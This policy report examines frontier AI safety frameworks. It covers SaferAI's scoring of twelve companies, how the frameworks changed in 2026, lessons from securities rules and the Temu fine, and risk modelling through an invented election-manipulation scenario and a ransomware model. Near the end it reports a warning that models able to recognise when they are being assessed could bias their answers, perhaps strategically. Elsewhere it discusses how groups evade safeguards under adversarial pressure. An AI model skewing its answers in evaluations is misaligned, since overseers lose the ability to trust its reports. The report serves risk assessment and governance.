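Capture-the-flag exercises are practice hacking tasks in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The jump is good evidence of fast progress, but the percentages don't show which real systems the newer model could break into or what score would count as "high", the second-highest level on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI also said, without giving a number, that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach that level. This statement is more useful than the scores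 to a reader who wants to know what the company will do.

The December 2025 version of xAI's Framework has a similar contrast. It describes Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level hacking tasks in six categories, but sets no score at which xAI would hold back a release. Its short sentence about human professionals contains no figures, yet an outside tester could refute it in an afternoon with a sufficiently capable model.

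The same thing could happen with the invented election scenario. Suppose the provider reports that its model refused 98.4% of 12,000 election-related requests in 24 languages, up from 96.1% for its predecessor. (These figures are also invented.) The group would mostly ask for one message at a time, each meant to sound like an ordinary reply from a fellow citizen, and a filter would classify few of those requests as election-related. The provider has also not said what refusal rate would have stopped the release.

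Suppose the provider instead writes that testers with no AI training, using a paid account, could not get the model to pose as a local voter for a whole conversation, and that if anyone manages it, the head of safety will switch off the messaging connection within a day. This description is much shorter and names an actor, a step in the scenario, a result that would refute the claim, a decision and a person responsible. Its weak point is measurement, because the provider does not say how many testers tried or for how long, though an AI Office official could ask for those details in one email.

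### SaferAI's study of twelve Frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, applies a much longer checklist than these five tests. It covers twelve companies that had published a Framework, as they promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A later revision mentions Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite but does not score it.

The researchers adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores, and published a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each. Scores range from 0%, when a company does not mention a practice, to 100%, for an exemplary description. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

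Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, although SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's Framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

SaferAI also combined the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which would score 54%. The gap between this framework's scores and the typical company's varies a lot across the four equally weighted groups of criteria.

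| Group of criteria | Median company | Best practice of every peer combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (mitigations and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding and modelling risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (risk limits and thresholds) | 17% | 39% |

The researchers found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" are common in promises to pause development, where they matter most. xAI, for example, says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and only if running it would "materially and unjustifiably" raise a risk. Company executives usually make the final decision. The Code itself uses "appropriate" constantly, so not every use should count against a company. The word weakens a commitment more in a sentence about who will stop a release than in one about which experts to invite.

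Only Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) did reasonably well on risk modelling, by publishing concrete scenarios or causal steps. SaferAI considered xAI's list of steps towards a biological or chemical weapon to be the best in the industry. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds.

The study also found no company with a clear numerical target for its safeguards against misuse. xAI arguably had one by December 2025, when it required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark.

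Two companies changed their Frameworks while SaferAI was working, and both weakened some promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped its commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards and changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify". In version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0's two cyber thresholds, which had quantitative benchmarks, with a single general one. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its risks with competitors'. Neither company explained its changes well enough for outsiders to tell whether they reflected lessons learned or a retreat from earlier commitments.

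SaferAI acknowledges that its study scored documents, so a company with careful staff but a thin Framework scores badly, while one that ignores its own well-written Framework scores better than it should. The researchers cite xAI as an example of the second problem because it released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and tests), despite promising to share evaluation results. They also scored whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high.

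The choice of documents also limits the assessment. SaferAI left out system cards, partly because their detail varies so much. But a Framework covers all of a company's models and has to be fairly general, so a provider could describe specific dangers very well in its reports on single models and get no credit for it under the 65 criteria. The criteria are much better for finding missing promises than for measuring how well a company understands its latest model.

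### What changed in 2026

Most of the twelve scores are now for old versions of the texts. Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces back to the first version. Version 3.0 also added Risk Reports that quantify risk across all deployed models. By SaferAI's method, Anthropic would probably lose points for the first change and might gain some for the second. SaferAI credits the company with explaining its reasons at length.

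Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added "tracked capability levels", which trigger a proportionate assessment before a model reaches the critical threshold. Version 3.1 also recommends stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, according to the summary in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The tracked levels do not cover cyber offence, where the company kept its one general threshold.

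Meta became more specific, especially about its reports. It now promises to publish a "preparedness report" with each frontier model release, including evaluation results and the reasons for deployment. xAI became less specific. In June 2026 it removed the numerical limits of 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, the names of its benchmarks, and the list of weapon-making steps that SaferAI had singled out for praise, although it also added harmful manipulation as a risk and promised a full assessment at least once a year.

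The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that five large developers had published fuller Frameworks with "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide. For Frameworks alone, it gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

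SaferAI had placed Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, so the two ratings order these companies differently. The ratings use different criteria, and such a small lead is weak evidence for ranking Meta higher.

### Why providers write in general terms

Google DeepMind gives the most common reason, which is that "the science of AI risk assessment is still developing", so its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic similarly wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research had come to depend on more subjective judgements than it would like. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a clear threshold for cyber offence is hard to set because vulnerabilities keep appearing and disappearing.

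This is a good reason for missing numbers, and it fits SaferAI's results for analysis and evaluation, where even the best practices of all twelve companies combined score only 39%. It does not explain why some companies do well on governance and most do badly, since naming the person who can stop a release requires no new science.

A provider can describe how an attack would work even though the science is young. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) breaks AI-assisted phishing (tricking people with false messages) into realistic content, better targeting, automated infrastructure and high volume, and then considers countermeasures. A provider could at least say which of these four elements its model changes.

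OpenAI handles uncertainty more usefully in its passage on harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory", sets out no tiers in the public text, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it. A regulator considering the invented election scenario would learn from this to focus on what the monitoring looks for and how many voters could receive messages before anyone noticed.

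Security justifies leaving out some details better than others. xAI's list of weapon-making steps also described what its filters looked for, and the company may have decided that this helped attackers more than it informed the public. But an attacker gains very little from knowing who approves a release, or that the limit for a test is 1 in 20. Meta promises to explain its redactions as far as it safely can, which is a reasonable compromise because it lets readers distinguish details the company withheld from work it never did.

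Microsoft explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that it kept the wording general and described processes so that better evaluations could fit into them as the field matured. Meta similarly has no fixed set of evaluations for every model. Models improve so fast that a framework prescribing particular benchmarks could be out of date within months.

A company can get the same flexibility by revising a specific text. Anthropic published five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4, and lists the changes in a public log. Frequent revision makes a promise less valuable, because it may change next month. But outsiders can still compare one version with the next, which they can't do when the wording is loose enough to cover both the old practice and the new one.

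Companies are less likely to publish legal exposure than any other reason for describing risks in general terms. Possible fines under California's SB 53 give lawyers a reason for caution, and SaferAI notes that it is still unclear what counts as a breach. OpenAI keeps two documents, one to meet "baseline legal requirements" and the other for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A cautious lawyer might well recommend that arrangement, but it could also just be a way to keep legal and technical work separate.

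The timing of xAI's changes also fits this explanation. The company had numerical limits two days before California's law took effect and none by the following June. But xAI may have removed the limits because they were poor ones, and Meta became more specific in the same period.

The maximum fine for a single violation is also small, at less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face one. Companies may worry more about private lawsuits or bad publicity, which would give them a reason to stay vague. Securities regulators have seen the same incentive in the risk sections of company filings.

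None of this is a good reason to use a general formula in the Model Report, because both vague and precise statements there could help the Commission prove a breach of the AI Act.

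## How securities and platform regulators treat generic risk statements

Since 2005, listed companies in the United States have had to describe their main risk factors in their annual reports so that investors can judge them. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that these passages may also count as "meaningful cautionary language", which gives a company's forecasts legal protection. A cautious lawyer would therefore list every risk that might come up in a lawsuit, including those that every company faces.

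EU securities law tries to keep generic risks out of disclosure documents, while US rules allow them only at the end. The European Commission has gone further with online platforms, checking a company's risk assessment by having testers buy its products.

### Risk factors in EU prospectuses

A company publishes a prospectus when it offers shares or bonds to the public. Article 16 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1129* (2017), known as the Prospectus Regulation, limits the risk factors in a prospectus to those that are specific to the issuer or its securities and material to an investment decision. The issuer must judge materiality by the probability of the risk and the "expected magnitude" of its negative impact, as quoted in Better Regulation's *Article 16 Risk factors* (2020). This test is close to the AI Act's definition of risk.

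The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national regulators that approve prospectuses. ESMA (2019) issued guidelines for them on reviewing risk factors. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Prospectus Regulation*, a reviewer should challenge a risk factor if it has no clear and direct link to the issuer, if the issuer doesn't seem to have drafted it for its own case, or if it serves only as a disclaimer.

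For example, a reviewer could challenge a prospectus in which an airline said only that fuel prices might affect its profits. The airline could respond by adding what share of its costs goes on fuel and how much of next year's supply it has already bought at a fixed price. The reviewer only has to show that the text fails to connect the risk to this airline, not that the risk is unreal. The rest of the prospectus must also support the risk factor, so the reviewer can compare the fuel warning with the airline's description of its business.

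ESMA softened the guidelines before adopting them. A&O Shearman's *Final EU Guidelines on Disclosure of Risk Factors in Prospectuses* notes that the final version no longer mentions refusing approval when a risk factor's specificity is unclear. Reviewers still have leverage, because a company can't publish its prospectus without approval and usually wants to raise money soon.

The lobby group EuropeanIssuers raised two objections that also matter for AI. Its *Response to ESMA Consultation on Guidelines on Risk Factors* warned that a company forced to identify weak spots in its IT security would "invite" cyberattacks. This argument is much weaker for a Model Report, which isn't public. EuropeanIssuers also argued that a risk can be specific to a company even if others share it. For example, two banks that have lent heavily to the same property developer could truthfully print the same sentence,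 and both disclosures would fail the substitution test from the previous section.

### The SEC's separate heading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) long dealt with generic risk factors by writing to individual companies. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes a letter to Eagle Materials, a building materials supplier. The company had briefly warned that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. SEC official Rufus Decker called this "too broad and generic" and wrote that it was unclear why the risk would be unique to the company.

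In August 2020, the SEC (2020) amended its rules on risk factors. Companies must now group their risk factors under headings and put those that could apply to any company at the end, under "General Risk Factors" (Smith Anderson, *SEC Continues Effort to Modernize Disclosure Requirements*). They must also explain concisely how each risk affects them. If the section is longer than 15 pages, they must add a summary of at most two pages near the front. The amended rules apply to filings from 9 November 2020 (PLI, *Disclosure Modernization Continues*).

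The separate heading avoids arguments about whether to delete a risk that is real but widely shared, such as a recession, and readers know what to expect under it. But companies sort the risks themselves, and a company can keep a generic risk out of the last pages by adding a detail or two about itself. The generic text also stays in the filing, so lawyers still have the same reason to include it.

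A similar heading could work well in a Model Report. The provider would put everything that is true of all frontier models under it, and the AI Office could see at once how much of the report was specific to this model.

### Counting names and repeated phrases

Hope and colleagues tested whether investors benefit from specific risk factors, using annual reports that US companies filed from 2006 to 2011. A program that recognises names in text counted the mentions of people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates in each risk section, and the researchers divided the total by the section's word count. One of their example sentences, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", has two names in nine words and scores about 0.22. Their vaguer version, which refers to a geographic segment and a supplier, scores zero.

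They then had accounting students rate 95 risk sections by hand. The correlation between the students' ratings and the program's scores was 0.51, so the two agreed only moderately on individual documents. But when the researchers sorted the documents into five groups by the program's score, the students' average ratings followed the same order.

Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more and trading volume was higher in the three days around a filing if its risk section was more specific. This suggests that investors used the information, but not that it made their judgements more accurate. The researchers' evidence from Morgan Stanley, which requires its analysts to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company alongside their main one, is more relevant to accuracy. If analysts understand a company's risks, a wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic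 valuations should predict a large error in the main one a year later. The researchers found this pattern only for companies with highly specific risk sections.

These are correlations, and companies that describe their risks specifically may differ in other ways. The researchers controlled for many such differences. As a placebo test, they matched companies' 2006 scores with market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk sections in annual reports, and found no effect.

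Companies that spent heavily on research and development wrote less specifically, which the researchers attribute to fear of helping competitors. AI developers also spend heavily on research, so their public documents might be vague even if they had nothing embarrassing to disclose.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, measured boilerplate by looking for phrases that recur across companies' reports. Their sample covered more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States from 1998 to 2011. When countries made international accounting standards compulsory, annual reports became longer and contained less boilerplate. Textual qualities also correlated with how easily a company's shares traded and how many analysts followed it.

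Stricter rules don't always have this effect. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, found that US annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, although the SEC was asking for specific risk factors during part of that time. But *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) links boilerplate to some efficiency gains in US share offerings from 1996 to 2015.

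Neither kind of count measures whether a statement is true or important. The previous section gave two statements from an invented provider. The one about refusal rates would score well on Hope and colleagues' measure because it contains two percentages. The one about testers with a paid account is more useful, but it would score zero because it contains no name, sum or date.

A program that counts the names in a text also can't identify an important name that is missing. Hope and colleagues mention that investors sued Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, in September 2015 because its risk section discussed competition without naming its competitor Overstock.

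Counting shared phrases is an especially poor way to identify generic risk statements in AI providers' documents, because some shared wording is legitimate and there are only about a dozen published Frameworks to compare. A provider can also now use a language model to reword an empty sentence in seconds. The counts could do little more than help a regulator choose which passages to read first.

### How the Commission tested Temu's assessment

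The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal products. Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, had 93.7 million monthly users in the EU by July 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

The Commission opened proceedings against Temu in October 2024. In July 2025, it preliminarily found that the company's risk assessment was "inaccurate and relying on general industry information" instead of details about Temu's own marketplace, Fortune reported.

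The Commission checked whether general information about the industry was accurate for Temu's marketplace. It had an independent testing organisation buy products as ordinary customers would, in a "mystery shopping exercise". A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission also used data from customs and market surveillance authorities, which showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested.

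The Commission's announcement contains no exact percentages, and tests of a few product types can't establish what share of all products on Temu is illegal. The tests could still contradict Temu's assessment, because it rated the chance of encountering illegal items far too low.

On 28 May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu €200 million for failing to assess its risks properly. The table pairs each of the three faults described in the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) with a counterpart in the invented election scenario.

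| Fault in Temu's assessment | Counterpart in the invented election scenario |
|---|---|
| It relied on general information about online retail, not evidence about Temu's own service | The provider cites research on AI persuasion but has not tested its own model |
| It seriously underestimated how often shoppers were likely to encounter illegal items | The provider writes that its safeguards stop such groups, but testers with a paid account get the model to pose as a voter anyway |
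| It did not properly assess how recommendations and influencer promotions could spread illegal products | The provider tests the model alone, without the messaging service and the voter data |

Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. But later improvements could not make the 2024 assessment adequate, and the Commission had also considered an interim report from 2025.

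On 26 October 2026, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the breach. Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment.

Three weeks later, the European Commission turned from Temu's risk assessment to its safeguards. *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, dated 17 November 2026, describes ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. If the Commission confirms this preliminary finding, Temu will have breached two separate duties, to assess its risks and to reduce them.

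The Commission has examined Temu's reasoning, and Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, sees a similar approach in the proceedings against Meta, where regulators have also looked at how the company builds and justifies its risk assessments.

### Grok's functions on X

Under the DSA, a large platform must assess its risks at least once a year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly to examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. Opening proceedings does not establish that X breached the DSA.

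This case is closer to the AI Act than the Temu case because it involves a general-purpose model, but it concerns X's duties as a platform. A platform could thoroughly assess a chatbot's effects on its users without examining whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. The reverse is also true, so neither assessment can replace the other.

### What carries over to AI models

Officials could apply ESMA's test to a Model Report almost unchanged. They could ask for the clear and direct link between a stated risk and the particular model, and treat a missing link as a reason to ask for more information. The Temu decision shows that the Commission is willing to fine a company for a poor risk assessment as a breach in itself, though it isn't a precedent for the AI Act, which is a different law with different wording.

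A prospectus warns investors about losses they could suffer themselves, and they can respond by paying less for the shares. Providers of AI models, however, mostly describe harms to other people, such as the voters in the invented election scenario, who can't respond in that way. The AI Office therefore has to do much of the scrutiny that investors and analysts share in financial markets. It also can't delay a release because a document is vague, as a securities reviewer can delay an offering, because providers don't need its approval to release a model.

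The complaint about general information also applies differently to model providers. Temu had a running marketplace and could have tested its own products. Before release, a provider has no record of how the public uses its new model, so it can reasonably start from incidents and research involving other models, and the Code asks for such outside information. A provider that relies only on this information when it could have tested its own model repeats Temu's mistake.

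Slow enforcement is a bigger problem for AI than for online platforms. The Commission took almost 19 months from opening the Temu case to imposing the fine, while OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about three months apart. Temu objected that the evidence was outdated, and an AI provider could make that objection much more strongly, since the model in question might no longer be on sale.

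Mystery shopping could test for parts of some AI risks. In the invented election scenario, testers could open ordinary paid accounts, connect the model to a messaging service and see whether the provider noticed. They could also check whether the model kept up a false persona with volunteers. They could not try to keep real voters at home, so they would have to estimate the effect on turnout from other evidence.

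For the gravest risks, regulators have no failure rate like that of Temu's chargers to compare with a provider's estimate. No one has caused a pandemic with the help of an AI model, for example, but the lack of past cases is only weak reassurance when the first could kill millions of people. Testers can measure whether a model gives a novice useful help with one step towards a weapon, but the provider must also account for all the other steps to estimate the probability of harm.

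## Modelling and estimating the risk in a scenario

A provider needs a risk model to account for all the steps between an AI model and a harm. A risk model is a structured description from which the provider can estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. In finance, the term usually means a mathematical representation, but Chin observes that definitions for AI put less emphasis on numbers. Chin's own risk models are flowcharts without probabilities. Such flowcharts can help a provider see where to intervene, but not how much harm an intervention would prevent.

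The Code requires signatories to use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" to model and estimate risks, but it doesn't define the state of the art for either task. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

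An event tree starts from one event and branches forwards. In the invented election scenario, the group opens its accounts, and the provider's checks either catch it or don't. If they don't, a voter either replies to the message or ignores it, and so on until the voter votes or stays at home. The analyst gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that path.

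Fault trees work backwards from the harm to its causes, as in the earlier disinformation example. Their branches meet at "and" gates, where every cause must occur, and "or" gates, where any one is enough. Suppose two unrelated causes have probabilities of 20% and 30%. The chance that both occur is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The chance that at least one occurs is 20% + 30% − 6%, or 44%. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to use both kinds of tree, to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident.

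Causes are often related, and then multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong answer. Suppose the account checks and the model's refusals each fail against one group in five. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail against one group in 25. But if the same skilled fifth of groups gets past both, the joint failure rate is one in five.

A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item's probability depends on the items that influence it. The group's skill would influence its chance of getting past each safeguard. The analyst can also use the network to update estimates. If a group has got past the account checks, it is more likely to be skilled, and so more likely to get past the refusals too.

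A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent a cycle in which a provider blocks accounts, the group changes its methods and the provider responds again. The analyst must also supply a probability for every combination of an event's causes, and ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations.

### Arithmetic for the election scenario

The figures in this example are invented. The group contacts 1,000,000 voters, and 100,000 of them get into a conversation. With older tools, the group would keep 0.5% of those 100,000 from voting, or 500 people. With the provider's model and no safeguards, it would keep 2% from voting, or 2,000 people. The model therefore adds 1,500 people to the 500 the group could have kept from voting anyway.

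Now suppose that the provider's safeguards stop some of the conversations, and that the group falls back on older tools for those.

| Share of conversations stopped | Kept from voting by the model | Kept from voting by older tools | Total | Excess over older tools alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 × 2% = 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 80% | 20,000 × 2% = 400 | 80,000 × 0.5% = 400 | 800 | 300 |
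| 40% | 60,000 × 2% = 1,200 | 40,000 × 0.5% = 200 | 1,400 | 900 |

The assumption about older tools is easy to forget. Without it, the total at a stop rate of 80% would be 400, and the model would appear to have saved 100 votes.

The excess is 1,500 multiplied by the share of conversations that the safeguards fail to stop. When determined evasion cuts the stop rate from 80% to 40%, that share rises from 20% to 60% and the excess from 300 to 900. If the provider would release the model at 300 but not at 900, its decision depends on the stop rate under pressure, so it has to measure that rate while testers are trying hard to evade the safeguards. The Code supports this approach, since it requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

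The other inputs also affect the result. If the model kept 3% of voters at home instead of 2%, the excess at a stop rate of 80% would be 500. If twice as many voters replied, every figure in the table would double. But the provider controls the stop rate most directly, and the group has strong reason to try to change it.

These figures also assume that the group goes ahead with the campaign. For a full risk estimate, the provider needs to know how likely that is and how many groups might try one. It also has to judge how much the losses matter. An excess of 900 lost votes would probably not change a national result, but it could decide a close race in one constituency.

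### What form the estimate can take

Signatories can express risk estimates in many formats. Samwald and colleagues give three examples in the Code: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a verbal matrix such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", and a numerical range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. Signatories can also use a probability distribution or another "adequate" format. Some methods are neither purely verbal nor purely numerical, such as the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which uses standard scales for likelihood and impact to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

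"Moderate" could describe an excess of 300 voters or one of 900, and a provider that used only the word could finish its assessment without noticing that it didn't know which was right. If it reported a range of 300 to 900, an official would probably ask why the range was so wide, and the provider would have to point to the stop rate. Lost votes are awkward to express in euros, but the provider could count people instead.

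The Model Report must contain the estimates and explain the provider's assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. In the election scenario, this means comparing 300 or 900 with 1,500. A provider that reported only the lower figure would omit part of what the Code requires.

### SaferAI's model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

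SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the most detailed published risk models. It covers the nine cyber scenarios mentioned earlier, which range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. The model estimates each scenario's expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

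In the worked example, criminals carry out ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees, locking and stealing their data and demanding payment. The table gives the estimates assuming that AI is of no real help to the attackers.

| Factor | Best estimate | Range (5th to 95th percentile) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | Industry and police reports, narrowed by assumptions |
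| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Working time per attack and past attack numbers |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Given only for single steps | Probabilities of the steps, multiplied together |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $50,000 to $400,000 in ransom, plus $0.3 million to $1.5 million in recovery costs | Surveys of companies and data on ransom payments |

The product is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

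The figure of ten groups shows how much such an estimate can depend on judgement. Murray and colleagues start from about 700 criminal affiliates worldwide and assume that roughly 200 are groups of the right size and skill. They then assume that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both lock and steal data, and that 29% of those break in by the method in the scenario. The sources for the share that both lock and steal data were hard to reconcile, and the researchers chose the most directly usable one. If they had used 80% instead of 40% for that share, the estimated damage would have doubled.

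They also checked whether the result was plausible. It implies that each member of a group brings in about $210,000 a year before costs, and that all affiliates together collect about $600 million a year in ransom payments. A published estimate for 2024 is $813 million. The comparison is a useful check on the ransom figures, but not on the much larger recovery costs.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid a reward. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a given task. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario. Each had to supply 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, which they revised after discussing them in a workshop.

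For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five fictional experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their answers with those of the human experts.

Finally, the researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The result was a spread of possible damages.

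With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario gave yearly damage between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion in nine out of ten runs, with a most likely value of about $103 million. With an AI able to solve the hardest tasks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion and the most likely value $196 million. Models have improved so much since October 2025 that the second estimate probably better reflects the current risk.

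The figures of $102 million and $103 million don't show whether AI made a difference, because the baseline is a product of single best estimates and the later figure comes from the simulation. When the researchers compared simulated averages, the estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 was higher in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. In the simulated experts' reasoning, AI tools could mislead or slow down capable attackers. But their estimates also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones, which lowers the average, so the fall may be due more to how the risk was estimated than to AI's effect on attackers.

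Human and simulated experts agreed fairly well on probabilities, differing by no more than 6% on average. They disagreed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so in some comparisons the humans' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

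The risk model also leaves out safeguards by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, which is like setting the stop rate in the election scenario to zero. The researchers argue that users could still get around the safeguards of even the most advanced AI models, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. A provider assessing whether its own safeguards are good enough would need that factor from the start.

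### Why combine scenarios with numbers

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They think publishing numbers is useful mainly because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

Touzet and colleagues, also at SaferAI, argue that risk assessment needs both scenarios and estimates. A company needs estimates to decide which of two scenarios to spend money on, or which step of a scenario to make harder. Researchers who work without scenarios tend to quantify whatever is easy to measure. The election example gives this argument a little support, because the arithmetic showed, before anyone had run a test, that the provider should measure the stop rate under pressure.

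Critics worry about false precision, and Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially exact-looking ones. In the ransomware scenario, the upper end of the range is about 200 times the lower end. A range that wide at least makes the uncertainty plain, and it can still help with comparisons. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may give different estimates of the damage but the same answer on which safeguard would reduce it most. Such estimates are good enough for choosing safeguards but much less useful for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because the acceptable limit could easily lie inside the range.

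More detail won't necessarily narrow the range. Each extra factor needs its own evidence, and the number of pairs that might be related grows faster than the number of factors, from ten pairs with five factors to 45 with ten. Most current risk models treat the factors as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem, but don't remove it, by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded and by tying the estimates to the same benchmarks. The workshop paper suggests that using fewer factors may be more practical.

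The risk of unprecedented events is harder to estimate. If nobody has ever carried out a certain kind of attack, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero, even if AI makes the attack possible. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check an AI risk model this way, because the catastrophes it covers have not happened and its purpose is to help prevent them.

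Researchers can still check parts of a risk model. They can run a controlled trial of one step, such as measuring how much an AI helps novices with a task, and compare the result with the experts' estimate. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the conclusion. Passing these checks makes a risk model more credible, but it can still omit an important step.

Expert disagreement can be informative if modellers preserve it. Murray and colleagues drew all the values in each run from one expert, so the spread of results reflected the experts' differences of opinion. They also published summaries of the experts' reasons. Some experts doubted that AI would bring many new groups into ransomware, because they thought the main obstacle was gaining acceptance from criminal partners, not technical skill. Others expected newcomers to work without partners. Research on how criminals recruit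 could help settle that question.

Some disagreements were less useful. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower. Experts also differed greatly in whether they gave wider ranges when their views were far from the group's, so some were probably much too confident.

Simulated experts would be far cheaper, but using them is circular because AI would be estimating the danger of AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that as models become more capable and better at recognising when they are part of an assessment, their answers could become biased, perhaps strategically. They don't rule out the method, because human experts are so scarce, but they want it tested against known outcomes and combined with human oversight.

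### Open problems from the expert workshop

Eleven researchers, four of whom work at SaferAI, wrote the workshop paper. Its list of open problems is therefore not an independent assessment of SaferAI's method, though it describes the method's weaknesses frankly.

Incomplete coverage of scenarios may be the most important problem for a regulator. Nobody can model every scenario, so the total risk from those a provider has modelled is best read as a minimum. To show that an AI model is safe enough, the provider needs an estimate closer to the maximum risk. Researchers have no agreed way to tell how much of the total risk a set of scenarios covers, even for cyberattacks, let alone for loss of control.

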